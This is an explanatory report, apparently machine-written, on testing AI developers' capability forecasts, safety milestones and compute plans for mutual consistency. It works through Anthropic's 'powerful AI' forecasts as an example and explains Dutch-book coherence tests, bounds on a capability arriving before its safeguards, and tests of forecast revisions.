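# Checking AI Developers' Forecasts and Safety Plans for Mutual Consistency

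## What developers claim, and how their claims are made comparable

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, publicly predict what their systems will be able to do and by when, set dates for having safeguards in place, announce purchases of computing power, and describe how they will limit particular harms. Checking these statements for mutual consistency means asking whether all of one organization's claims could be true, or could be carried out, together. An outsider can do much of this from public documents, without knowing which claims will turn out to be right.

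Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes dated safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last revised on October 19, 2026. It says there that it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its target date for broadly strengthening its internal systems against people trying to steal its models or tamper with their training is July 1, 2027, so the capability may arrive some months before these protections. Anthropic also expects to have accomplished "most" of its listed goals by the time of such automation. Whether these claims are consistent depends on how probable Anthropic means by "plausible" and on whether the security goal is among those it expects to have accomplished by then.

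### Kinds of claim

The claims compared here include capability timelines, safety milestones and compute plans. A capability timeline is a prediction of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. A safety milestone is a dated target or commitment to have a particular safeguard, test or security measure in place, such as the July 2027 goal. A compute plan is the amount of computing power ("compute") a developer expects to buy or use by a given date, measured in chips, operations, electrical power or money.

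A harm-mitigation schedule ties the reduction of a particular harm to a date or to a stage of capability. Anthropic's roadmap contains one for chemical and biological weapons. If the company determines that its models could significantly help, for example, expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, it will extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. This schedule has no calendar date, so an outsider can estimate when it would take effect only by using a date from a capability timeline, which is one reason to read the four kinds of claim together.

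Claims also differ in how far they bind the speaker. A forecast states how likely something is by a given date, whether or not the speaker is trying to bring it about. A target is a result that an organization says it is working towards by a given date, without promising it. A commitment binds the speaker to act, and many commitments in AI safety are conditional. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organization METR, lists commitments to stop deploying or developing a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much looser commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

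In practice, these kinds of claims can be hard to tell apart. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic describes its roadmap items as public goals rather than commitments, and that even what it does call commitments hardly bind it. Distinguishing the claims is still useful because they can fail in different ways. A company can reasonably aim for July 2027 while privately giving itself a 40 percent chance of making it, but two forecasts of the same event by the same speaker should agree.

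### How claims can fail to fit

The clearest kind of inconsistency is a contradiction, where two claims cannot both be true. Anthropic's roadmap contained a small one in 2026. In May, the company reset the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research to September 30, but the roadmap's main text said September 15 until Anthropic corrected the typo on July 29.

Probabilities can be inconsistent even when no two sentences contradict each other. A forecaster who gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028 cannot consistently give it 70 percent by the end of 2027, because anything that happens by the earlier date has also happened by the later one. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. If none could, a bettor can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds that together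 lose the forecaster money whatever happens.

A developer may also schedule a safeguard for after the capability it is meant to address is expected to arrive. This mismatch is easy to overlook because every claim can come true on time and the plan can still fail at its purpose.

A plan may also need more staff, money, chips or electricity than the developer will have. When Anthropic moved its moonshot deadline from May 15 to September 30, it said it wanted the relevant resources for the July 2027 security goal. Each date may have been feasible alone, but an outsider could hardly have predicted the conflict because Anthropic does not publish how many people work on each goal. Outsiders can add up electricity and money more easily than staff.

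The last mismatch is between stated belief and conduct, and it is the easiest to allege unfairly. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. In November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), a group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This conduct is inconsistent with Amodei's stated belief only if that belief calls for slowing down alone. His plan had three steps, and in September Anthropic took on only one of them by itself, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments. A person can believe that everyone should slow down together and also that slowing down alone would achieve little.

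These tests check whether a developer's claims are consistent, not whether they are accurate. A developer that expected almost no progress, bought few chips and planned few safeguards would be consistent and quite possibly wrong. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what people can) around a 6 percent chance of coming true. That disagreement is about accuracy, and it would stand even if Anthropic's claims were fully consistent. The estimate also predates the summer of 2026, and Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since then.

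A consistency check cannot show whether a developer is sincere, because an insincere company could carefully align its claims and a sincere one can contradict itself through sloppiness. Readers may suspect, for example, that Anthropic worded its best-known forecast to suit its audience, since it made the forecast while asking the US government for export controls and new power supply.

### Building a claim table

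Each organization's claims go into a claim table, with one row per claim and columns for source, date, speaker, event, deadline, stated confidence and conditions. Most of the difficulty is in filling in the table.

Anyone compiling these claims needs to establish early who made each one, because a disagreement between two people does not make either of them inconsistent. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a probability of 60 percent or more that AI research and development with no human involved happens by the end of 2028. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and his figure is much more precise than the roadmap's "plausible", but he gave it in the first person in his own newsletter. A cautious compiler gives most weight to documents issued in the company's name, then to essays signed by the chief executive, then to statements by other executives, and checks each speaker's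 claims for consistency separately before comparing across speakers. Redwood Research is less strict and refers to "Anthropic's prediction", reasoning that the company issues official predictions and that Amodei in many ways represents it. Redwood acknowledges in the same analysis that its author knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected such capable AI so soon.

A fair test compares claims that were in force on the same day. A difference between a 2024 forecast and a 2026 goal mostly shows that the developer changed its mind, which is no fault. Anthropic makes it fairly easy to tell which claims were current, because it logs changes to its roadmap by date and keeps the old wording in *Previous goals*. One example is a goal on testing its own safeguards, which it set on February 19, 2026 for January 1, 2027 and completed on October 6. Even so, Anthropic retired its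 goal on upholding Claude's Constitution, the document describing how its models should behave, on October 19, but the current page still lists measures for upholding that document among the things it expects to have done before research automation arrives. For companies without such a log, outsiders have to keep one. The Midas Project, which published *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, tracks changes to developers' safety policies and violations of them on a dashboard called Watchtower.

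Two documents may also use similar words for different events. Clark's event is a system that could plausibly build its own successor without help. Anthropic's roadmap describes systems that could fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of research teams, so a large speed-up would count even if people still did some of the work. If one event contains another, their forecasts can still be checked against each other, because the contained event can never be the more probable of the two. If the events merely overlap, no such inequality holds, and the table should list them as different events. Deadlines can also be ambiguous. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark also gave a figure of 30 percent "by 2027", which could mean before that year begins or before it ends. His two figures are coherent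 on either reading, since the later deadline has the higher probability, but the twelve-month difference would matter a lot in a comparison with somebody else's forecast.

Claims that use words like "expect" and "could" are the hardest to compare. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-aligned neighbors was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, as he reported in a 1964 essay on words of estimative probability. The US intelligence community has since defined such terms by directive, with "likely", for instance, meaning 55 to 80 percent, but AI developers have no shared definitions.

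The compiler therefore has to assign probability ranges to developers' words and publish them, so that others can rerun the check with different ones. Redwood Research reads Anthropic's "we expect" as a probability above 50 percent and its "could" as a substantial chance, perhaps above 25 percent, and uses about 50 percent as a working value for the forecast as a whole. A single value is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the verdict changes within the range, which is what an outsider most wants to know. Taken literally, "could" sets a minimum probability but no maximum, since someone who thinks an event 90 percent likely can truthfully say that it could happen. In ordinary use, it suggests that the speaker was unwilling to say "probably". The table should include both readings, as well as a range for "plausible", which might reasonably cover anything from 10 to 50 percent.

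Conditions go in their own column. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that if AI's scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power, continue for only another year or two, "powerful AI" is likely. Write A for the continuation and B for powerful AI. The sentence gives P(B | A), the probability of B supposing A, whereas a comparison with an unconditional forecast needs

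P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A).

If "likely" means 70 percent and the scaling laws have an 80 percent chance of continuing, P(B) is at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. Amodei gave no figure for P(A), the chance that the scaling laws continue, so the table has to mark the 80 percent as the compiler's.

For a conditional commitment, the column should list the trigger, who decides whether it has occurred, and the action that follows. The exact trigger can change the date by months. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes Anthropic's rule at the time, which treated a model as above a capability threshold (the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards) unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4. Under such a rule, safeguards are due as soon as the company is in doubt, which may be well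 before a model has the dangerous ability. If a commitment's trigger never occurs, the developer keeps the commitment without doing anything, so its feasibility matters in proportion to how likely the trigger is under the developer's own forecasts.

### A worked example: "powerful AI" by early 2027

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic responded to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan by sending a ten-page submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy and publishing a post about it. Both documents concern "powerful AI", which they define as AI that can match or exceed the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, work independently on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control physical equipment through digital connections.

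In the post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The submission's claim is weaker because "could" replaces "expect" and "as soon as" turns a window into an earliest date. Dropping "early" also adds some months. The post attributes its sentence to Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay's wording is weaker still. Amodei thought that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also be much further off. Redwood Research pointed out the mismatch in a footnote, and the original texts confirm it.

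In the submission's introduction, however, Anthropic stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before January 20, 2029. In the conclusion, it repeated the claim as something it believes.

In January 2026, Amodei restated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, assuming a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. The June 2026 version is the conditional forecast about scaling laws. The claim table below shows the sequence. Its ranges are working choices, and its deadlines are interpretations of somewhat imprecise phrases.

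| Source and date | Speaker | Deadline for powerful AI | Wording | Working range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Chief executive | End of 2026 | "could come as early as" | Above 0, no ceiling |
| Anthropic, post, March 2025 | Company | Middle of 2027 | "we expect" | Above 50% |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | Company | End of 2027 | "could emerge as soon as" | Literal: above 0, no ceiling. Ordinary: 10–50% |
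| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | Company | January 20, 2029 | "will be built" | 80–99% |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Chief executive | January 2028 | "decent chance" | 20–60% |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Chief executive | Middle of 2028 | "likely", if scaling laws continue | 55–80%, conditional |

The three company rows date from the same month and describe the same event, so these are the rows to compare. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of powerful AI by the middle of 2027, by the end of 2027 and by January 20, 2029. Coherence requires *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*. On the literal reading of "could", *b* can take any value above zero, and the claims are consistent because a set such as 60, 70 and 90 percent satisfies all three rows. On the ordinary reading, the claims are incoherent because *b* is at most 50 percent while the post puts *a* above 50 percent. Redwood Research's compromise of about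 50 percent for the early-2027 forecast makes the claims barely consistent, but only if Anthropic saw almost no chance of powerful AI arriving in the second half of 2027, which would be an odd thing to believe.

The sentence about the Administration does not settle whether the post and the submission conflict. Redwood Research guesses that "will be built" implies a probability of about 80 percent by January 2029, and notes that this would be compatible with only 25 percent by early 2027. The answer therefore depends on how the two documents are read. Loose summarizing by whoever wrote the post would explain the difference at least as well as conflicting views inside the company, and the submission, as the formal document, is the better guide to the company's position.

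The choice of wording also affects how a forecast is tested against other kinds of claim. Suppose a developer had planned a safeguard against powerful AI for the end of 2027. Under the post's wording, the safeguard would more likely than not come too late. Under the submission's wording, read in the ordinary way, the chance of its coming too late is between 10 and 50 percent, and the developer might defend the plan as a reasonable bet. The submission itself has no such date to test, because Anthropic recommended new security standards for AI computing clusters and a study of security for highly autonomous models without giving a deadline for either.

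Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, and it urged a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year. The first figure is a forecast about the industry and the second is a recommendation to a government; neither is a plan by Anthropic to buy anything. They still bear on the capability date, because Amodei's essay defined powerful AI partly by the ability to run millions of copies on the hardware used for training, and he noted there that this matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. If that definition applies, powerful AI in late 2026 would need the hardware slightly earlier than projected, while the submission's looser date is consistent with the projection. The definition in the submission and the post leaves out the millions of copies, so this mild tension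 depends on whether the post's reference to the essay is meant to include the fuller definition.

### Claims too vague to test

One objection to these tests is that a vague claim passes all of them. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. That statement is compatible with any probability strictly between zero and one. If a checker counts this as a success, developers can improve their record by saying less, and a company that publishes a dated, detailed roadmap will look worse than one that publishes generalities.

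The remedy is to report "untestable" as a separate result. Two claims are consistent on every reading if all combinations of values from their ranges are compatible, and inconsistent on every reading if none are. If only some combinations are compatible, the verdict depends on the reading, as with the post and the submission. A comparison is untestable if at least one claim is so vague that it wouldn't conflict with anything the developer might plausibly have said in the other. A checker should publish the number of untestable comparisons next to the number of failures, so that vagueness counts against the developer.

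That number may well be large. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their standing policies on which capabilities are dangerous and what must be done about them. It found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or tell whether it had kept its word. A developer that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

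Developers' claims would be easier to compare if developers disclosed more. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies share, before a major training run, the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, the expected capability level and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. The developer, the only party that knows these details, would then be supplying most of the columns of a claim table. However, the proposal covers one training run at a time and allows companies to share the information with trusted partners instead of the public.

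No published method appears to check whether capability timelines, safety milestones, compute plans and harm-mitigation schedules are consistent with one another. Existing reviews score safety frameworks or track changes to them, and analyses of forecasts mostly assess their accuracy. This report's method therefore has to borrow coherence tests from probability theory, the ordering of events from scenario analysis, rules for coding documents from comparative policy studies, and evidence about resources from financial reporting.

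## How probability theory tests a set of forecasts

Probability theory can show that a set of forecasts is inconsistent before anyone knows how events will turn out, using only the stated probabilities and the logical relations among the events. Forecasts can be checked directly, but checking a target or commitment requires a probability that the developer will meet it. Developers seldom state that probability, so the compiler of the claim table usually has to supply a range for it.

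### De Finetti's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. If the person would pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, buying both costs $1.02. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person loses two cents whether or not the statement is true. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of probabilities exposes its holder to a sure loss, and that no coherent set does.

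The notation here follows Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Take events E₁, …, Eₙ and divide the possible futures into atoms, the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. For two events, "the capability has arrived" and "its safeguards are in place", there are four atoms: both, only the first, only the second, and neither. An incidence matrix M records which atoms belong to which events, with Mᵢⱼ = 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it does not. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i. The stated probabilities are coherent if there are atom probabilities π₁, …, πₘ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, such that

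pᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ for every event i.

A bet with stake bᵢ on event i costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. De Finetti's theorem is that the probabilities are coherent if and only if no choice of stakes gives

Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) > 0 for every atom j.

If the stated probabilities come from some π, every bet has an average gain of zero under π, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every atom. To prove the converse, we can picture the coherent forecasts as a solid shape with flat faces. A flat surface separates any forecast outside the shape from the shape itself, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

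The bets are only a way of calculating, since no AI developer is offering to bet at its published probabilities. The "if and only if" is useful because, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, once a set of answers passes a test of this kind, no further test of the same answers can reject it as irrational. Andrews adds that the answers should come from a single agent in a single role, which is another reason to check each speaker separately.

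### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed profit

A plain pass or fail would treat a rounding slip like a serious conflict. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compute how much a bettor could be certain of winning. The bettor picks the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible:

maximize over b: minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The constraint caps the total stake at one unit. Without it, anyone who found a Dutch book could increase the profit without limit by raising the stakes. The resulting problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its optimal value is the arbitrage profit, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

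The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent:

arbitrage profit = min over π of maxᵢ |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ|.

The arbitrage profit equals the smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one probability moves. The proof uses a game in which an opponent names a coherent forecast, the bettor responds, and the outcome is drawn from the opponent's forecast. The bettor does best by staking the whole unit on the event where the stated probability and the opponent's differ most, which gains that difference on average. The opponent therefore names the coherent forecast closest to the stated one. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, the bettor does just as well when choosing first, which is the original arbitrage problem.

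Adding an event to the table can raise the profit but never lower it, so a developer that publishes twenty forecasts has more chances to be caught in an inconsistency than one that publishes three. A fair comparison between developers has to use the same events for each. A low profit doesn't show that forecasts are accurate. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

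The number of atoms can also be a problem. Ten logically unrelated events have 1,024 atoms, and thirty have more than a billion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large case, but that checking small groups of events remains easy. Most claim tables are small enough for a full check, because many of their rows are different deadlines for the same event. Four deadlines for one event make only five atoms, and two such events make 25.

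### Simple rules and a worked example

Many inconsistencies need no software. These rules follow from the theorem and cover most of what a claim table contains:

- An event and its complement have probabilities that sum to one.
- A later deadline cannot be less likely than an earlier one for the same event.
- A stronger event cannot be likelier than a weaker one that it implies. "AI does all research without people" cannot be likelier than "AI does most research".
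- The probability that A happens without B is at least P(A) − P(B).

The last rule is the least familiar. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of B, so if A is more likely than B, the probability of A without B is at least the difference between the two.

A hypothetical developer publishes three forecasts for mid-2027: a 0.40 probability that a dangerous capability has arrived, a 0.30 probability that the matching safeguards are in place, and a 0.05 probability that the capability has arrived without the safeguards. By the last rule, the third probability must be at least 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

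A bettor can exploit this by buying bets on the two underpriced events and selling a bet on the overpriced one, all of equal size. The table shows the gain on each bet for a stake of 1.

| Outcome by mid-2027 | Buy "capability without safeguards" at 0.05 | Buy "safeguards" at 0.30 | Sell "capability" at 0.40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and safeguards | −0.05 | +0.70 | −0.60 | +0.05 |
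| Capability only | +0.95 | −0.30 | −0.60 | +0.05 |
| Safeguards only | −0.05 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +1.05 |
| Neither | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.05 |

The bettor gains at least 0.05 on a total stake of 3, a guaranteed profit of about 0.017 per unit staked. No other bets can guarantee more, because moving each forecast by 0.017 makes the set coherent. The forecast for the capability falls to 0.383, the one for the safeguards rises to 0.317, and the one for the capability without safeguards rises to 0.067, the difference between the other two. Andrews and Sarkar found the same three-bet pattern in a language model's answers about stock returns, with a profit of about 0.011.

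Any two of the invented developer's forecasts are compatible, so comparing them only in pairs would miss the conflict. A small arbitrage profit can also accompany an important mistake. If the developer stands by its first two figures, the chance of an unprotected capability is at least twice what it told the public. The arbitrage profit is useful for ranking sets of forecasts by how incoherent they are, but a reader who cares about a particular risk should look at how far the forecast for that risk would have to change to make the set coherent.

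### Whether the capability comes before its safeguards

A developer that gives probabilities for several dates has in effect drawn a curve. Write F(t) for the probability that the capability arrives by date t, and G(t) for the probability that its safeguards are in place by then. If at any date the capability has arrived and the safeguards have not, the capability came first. The rule for A without B therefore gives, for every date t,

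P(capability before safeguards) ≥ F(t) − G(t),

and the date with the largest difference gives the strongest bound.

This is a case of a problem posed by the mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov, who asked what the separate distributions of two quantities imply about the distribution of their sum. Two authors independently published the answer in 1982. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) extends it to differences, including the difference between two dates. The paper's results imply that when the dates come in steps, such as quarters, some joint distribution attains the bound exactly, so nobody can improve on the bound without knowing how the two dates are related.

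The next table continues the invented example through 2027.

| Quarter of 2027 | Capability by end of quarter, F | Safeguards by end of quarter, G | F − G | Capability arrives in this quarter | Safeguards still missing at its end | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
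| Fourth | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The largest difference is 0.15, at the end of the third quarter. So there is at least a 15 percent chance that the capability arrives during 2027 and in an earlier quarter than its safeguards. A reader who compared only the year-end forecasts would miss this, because by then the safeguards are more likely than the capability to have arrived.

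If the two dates were independent, the probability would be the sum of the last column, 0.43, nearly three times the bound. The probability would fall to 0.15 only if the dates were coordinated in an implausible way. For example, the safeguards could never be ready by the end of September unless the capability had also arrived by then, and a capability that arrived in the fourth quarter would always get its safeguards in that quarter. The two curves on their own allow any probability from 0.15 to 0.65.

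Independence is a doubtful assumption when the same team or pool of compute serves both the capability and the safeguards. Improving the model takes the team's time away from safeguards, so an early capability tends to go with late safeguards. Training runs and safety tests can also compete for chips. If an earlier capability always meant later safeguards, the probability in the example would be 0.55. Other causes make the two dates move together. A late delivery of chips would delay both, AI systems that speed up research might speed up both, and a developer may finish its safeguards faster once it sees the capability coming. If an earlier capability always meant earlier safeguards, the probability would be 0.30. An outsider rarely knows which of these effects is stronger, so the result to report is the bound, with the value under independence next to it as an illustration.

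The bound of 0.15 counts safeguards as on time if they arrive in the same quarter as the capability. A stricter reader might count them as too late, since the model could have been in use for weeks. F should then be compared with the value of G one quarter earlier, which raises the bound to 0.25. Zhang and Richardson show that earlier published bounds on differences omitted this correction for dates with nonzero probability, which left those bounds valid but weaker than they could have been.

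The inequality can also give a minimum probability for a developer's safeguards when the developer has published only a date for them. Suppose the invented developer had published only its capability curve and a statement that the chance of reaching the capability unprotected was at most 5 percent. Since F is 0.55 at the end of the third quarter, the developer would have to believe that its safeguards were at least 50 percent likely to be in place by then. An outsider can compare that figure with what the developer says about its progress.

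### When the forecasts are ranges

Most developers state their forecasts in words, so most rows of a claim table contain ranges. De Finetti's argument doesn't quite fit ranges, because he assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price would be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, the statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, interprets the lower end of a range as the most a person would pay for the bet and the upper end as the least they would accept for selling it. Someone who uses "plausible" to mean 0.10 to 0.50 would neither buy nor sell the bet at a price of 0.30.

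With ranges, a set of claims is incoherent only if no choice of numbers within the ranges is coherent. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the range for event i, the question is whether any atom probabilities satisfy

lᵢ ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ ≤ uᵢ for every event i.

This is again a linear program. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's result that a bettor can force a sure loss exactly when the answer is no.

Suppose the three forecasts for mid-2027 were ranges around the original figures: 0.35 to 0.45 for the capability, 0.25 to 0.35 for the safeguards and 0.02 to 0.08 for the capability without safeguards. These forecasts pass because the ranges contain a consistent set of values, such as 0.36, 0.30 and 0.06. If the ranges were instead 0.40 to 0.50, 0.20 to 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.08, they would fail because no such set exists. The first probability would exceed the second by at least 0.10, so the third would also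 have to be at least 0.10, but its range ends at 0.08.

Walley's theory uses "coherence" in a stricter sense than the one used so far, requiring each end of every range to be compatible with the other ranges. The ranges that passed do not meet this standard. The capability cannot have a probability of 0.45, because the safeguards and the unprotected case together allow at most 0.35 + 0.08 = 0.43. This should not be held against the developer when the compiler chose the ranges. Narrowing the ranges to meet the standard is still informative, because it shows what the claims imply together. For example, the safeguards must have a probability of at least 0.27, although the range in the table starts at 0.25.

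### Changing a forecast

A developer can change its forecast without contradicting itself. Its forecasts must still be consistent over time, but this requirement concerns what the developer could have foreseen.

Suppose a developer says 0.40 today and everybody knows that it will say 0.50 next quarter. A bettor can buy at 0.40 now, sell at 0.50 later and keep 0.10 whatever happens. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, calls a sure loss built from bets at different times a diachronic Dutch book. If the rise is merely expected, the bettor's gain is an average instead of a certainty, but the developer still has no good reason to wait. A forecaster who expects to believe 0.50 on average next quarter should say 0.50 now. In symbols,

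E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t] = pₜ.

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Its next value may be higher or lower than the current one, but the forecaster cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

A coherent forecaster's revisions can still move repeatedly in the same direction. In the quarterly table, the probability that the capability arrives by the end of 2027 starts at 0.65. If the first quarter passes without it, the probability falls to 0.45/0.80, or 0.56. It falls to 0.42 after a second such quarter and 0.22 after a third. These revisions need not indicate bias, because they follow from conditioning the original curve on the capability not having arrived. Before each revision, there was some chance that the capability would arrive and the probability would rise to 1. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise and fall balanced exactly. Augenblick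 and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a similar example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and whose chances rise slightly each day he doesn't.

To test a series of revisions without knowing what the forecaster learned, Augenblick and Rabin compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)². Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.5 and zero once the answer is known. For a forecaster who updates correctly, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. The reason is that over a single step the difference between them simplifies to

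(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁),

and the second factor averages zero by the martingale property. A forecast that two coin tosses will both come up heads, for instance, starts with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16, and its average movement over the two tosses is also 3/16. More movement than this suggests that the forecaster keeps changing its mind without learning much. The test has a blind spot, since a revision that starts from exactly 0.5 always contributes zero.

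One company's revisions will rarely be enough for the test. For a single forecast that starts at 0.5 and runs until the answer is known, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement above 2.69 is enough to reject correct updating at the usual 5 percent level. A revision of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04 to movement, so a developer would need 68 such revisions to exceed the cutoff, which would take 17 years at one per quarter. The researchers suspect that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still require 33 revisions. The test cannot detect too little movement in a single forecast, because even a tiny amount can be correct.

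Pooling many forecasts makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20 percent more movement than there should have been. *How Much Can I Make* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports that movement in a survey of wage expectations was 518 percent of the reduction in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) adds a way to sort forecasts by the time left until the answer is known, to see whether excess movement depends on how informative the news is. A developer's forecasts would be hard to pool like this. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3, which is equivalent to 75 revisions of 20 percentage points. The series should also be independent, but one strong new model might lead a developer to revise all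 its forecasts on the same day.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which uses regression. It plots each change in belief against the belief before the change and measures the slope. The slope is zero for a forecaster who updates correctly. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so beliefs become more extreme whatever the evidence. The test was built for language models, which can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but with four or five points from one company, almost any slope could be due to chance.

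Translating words into numbers makes these tests less reliable. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random error in the recorded probabilities adds twice its variance to the excess movement at every step. If a compiler's reading of phrases like "decent chance" is off by about 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, each revision gains 0.02 of false movement, half of what a real 20-point revision contributes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that such noise can make a perfectly rational agent appear to over-react on both the movement test and the regression.

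Some developers predict a single date instead of a probability, and revisions to a date are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from correct updating if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A company that moves its expected date from 2027 to 2029 and back may be careless, but a reader can't tell from the dates alone.

An outsider can still check, without statistics, whether a developer has announced a revision in advance. If a company writes that it expects to raise its probability for 2028 once its next model is finished, that expectation conflicts with the forecast it is publishing today. A plan to review the forecast at that point does not conflict with it, because the review could raise or lower the probability.

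## Experiments on whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Researchers have studied how well a forecaster's consistency predicts accuracy, in people for decades and in language models since 2023. They have almost always used questions whose answers they already knew or would learn within months. The link matters most, however, for forecasts about dates like 2030, which nobody can score yet.

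*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that for every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. Suppose someone gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. Their Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether or not the event happens. Changing both forecasts to 50 percent improves the score slightly, to 0.25, again in either case. A forecaster can therefore improve incoherent forecasts without learning anything new, but coherent forecasts can be very accurate or very inaccurate. Forecasts of 90 and 10 percent, for example, would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not.

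### Experiments on people

Early studies mostly found no link between coherence and accuracy. In one, 125 professional economists estimated four probabilities about prostate cancer and testing for it, and the correlation between their coherence and accuracy was −0.06. Zhu and colleagues simulated this study with a model of how people estimate probabilities. The model predicted a weak positive correlation, which a study of this design had only a 21 percent chance of detecting.

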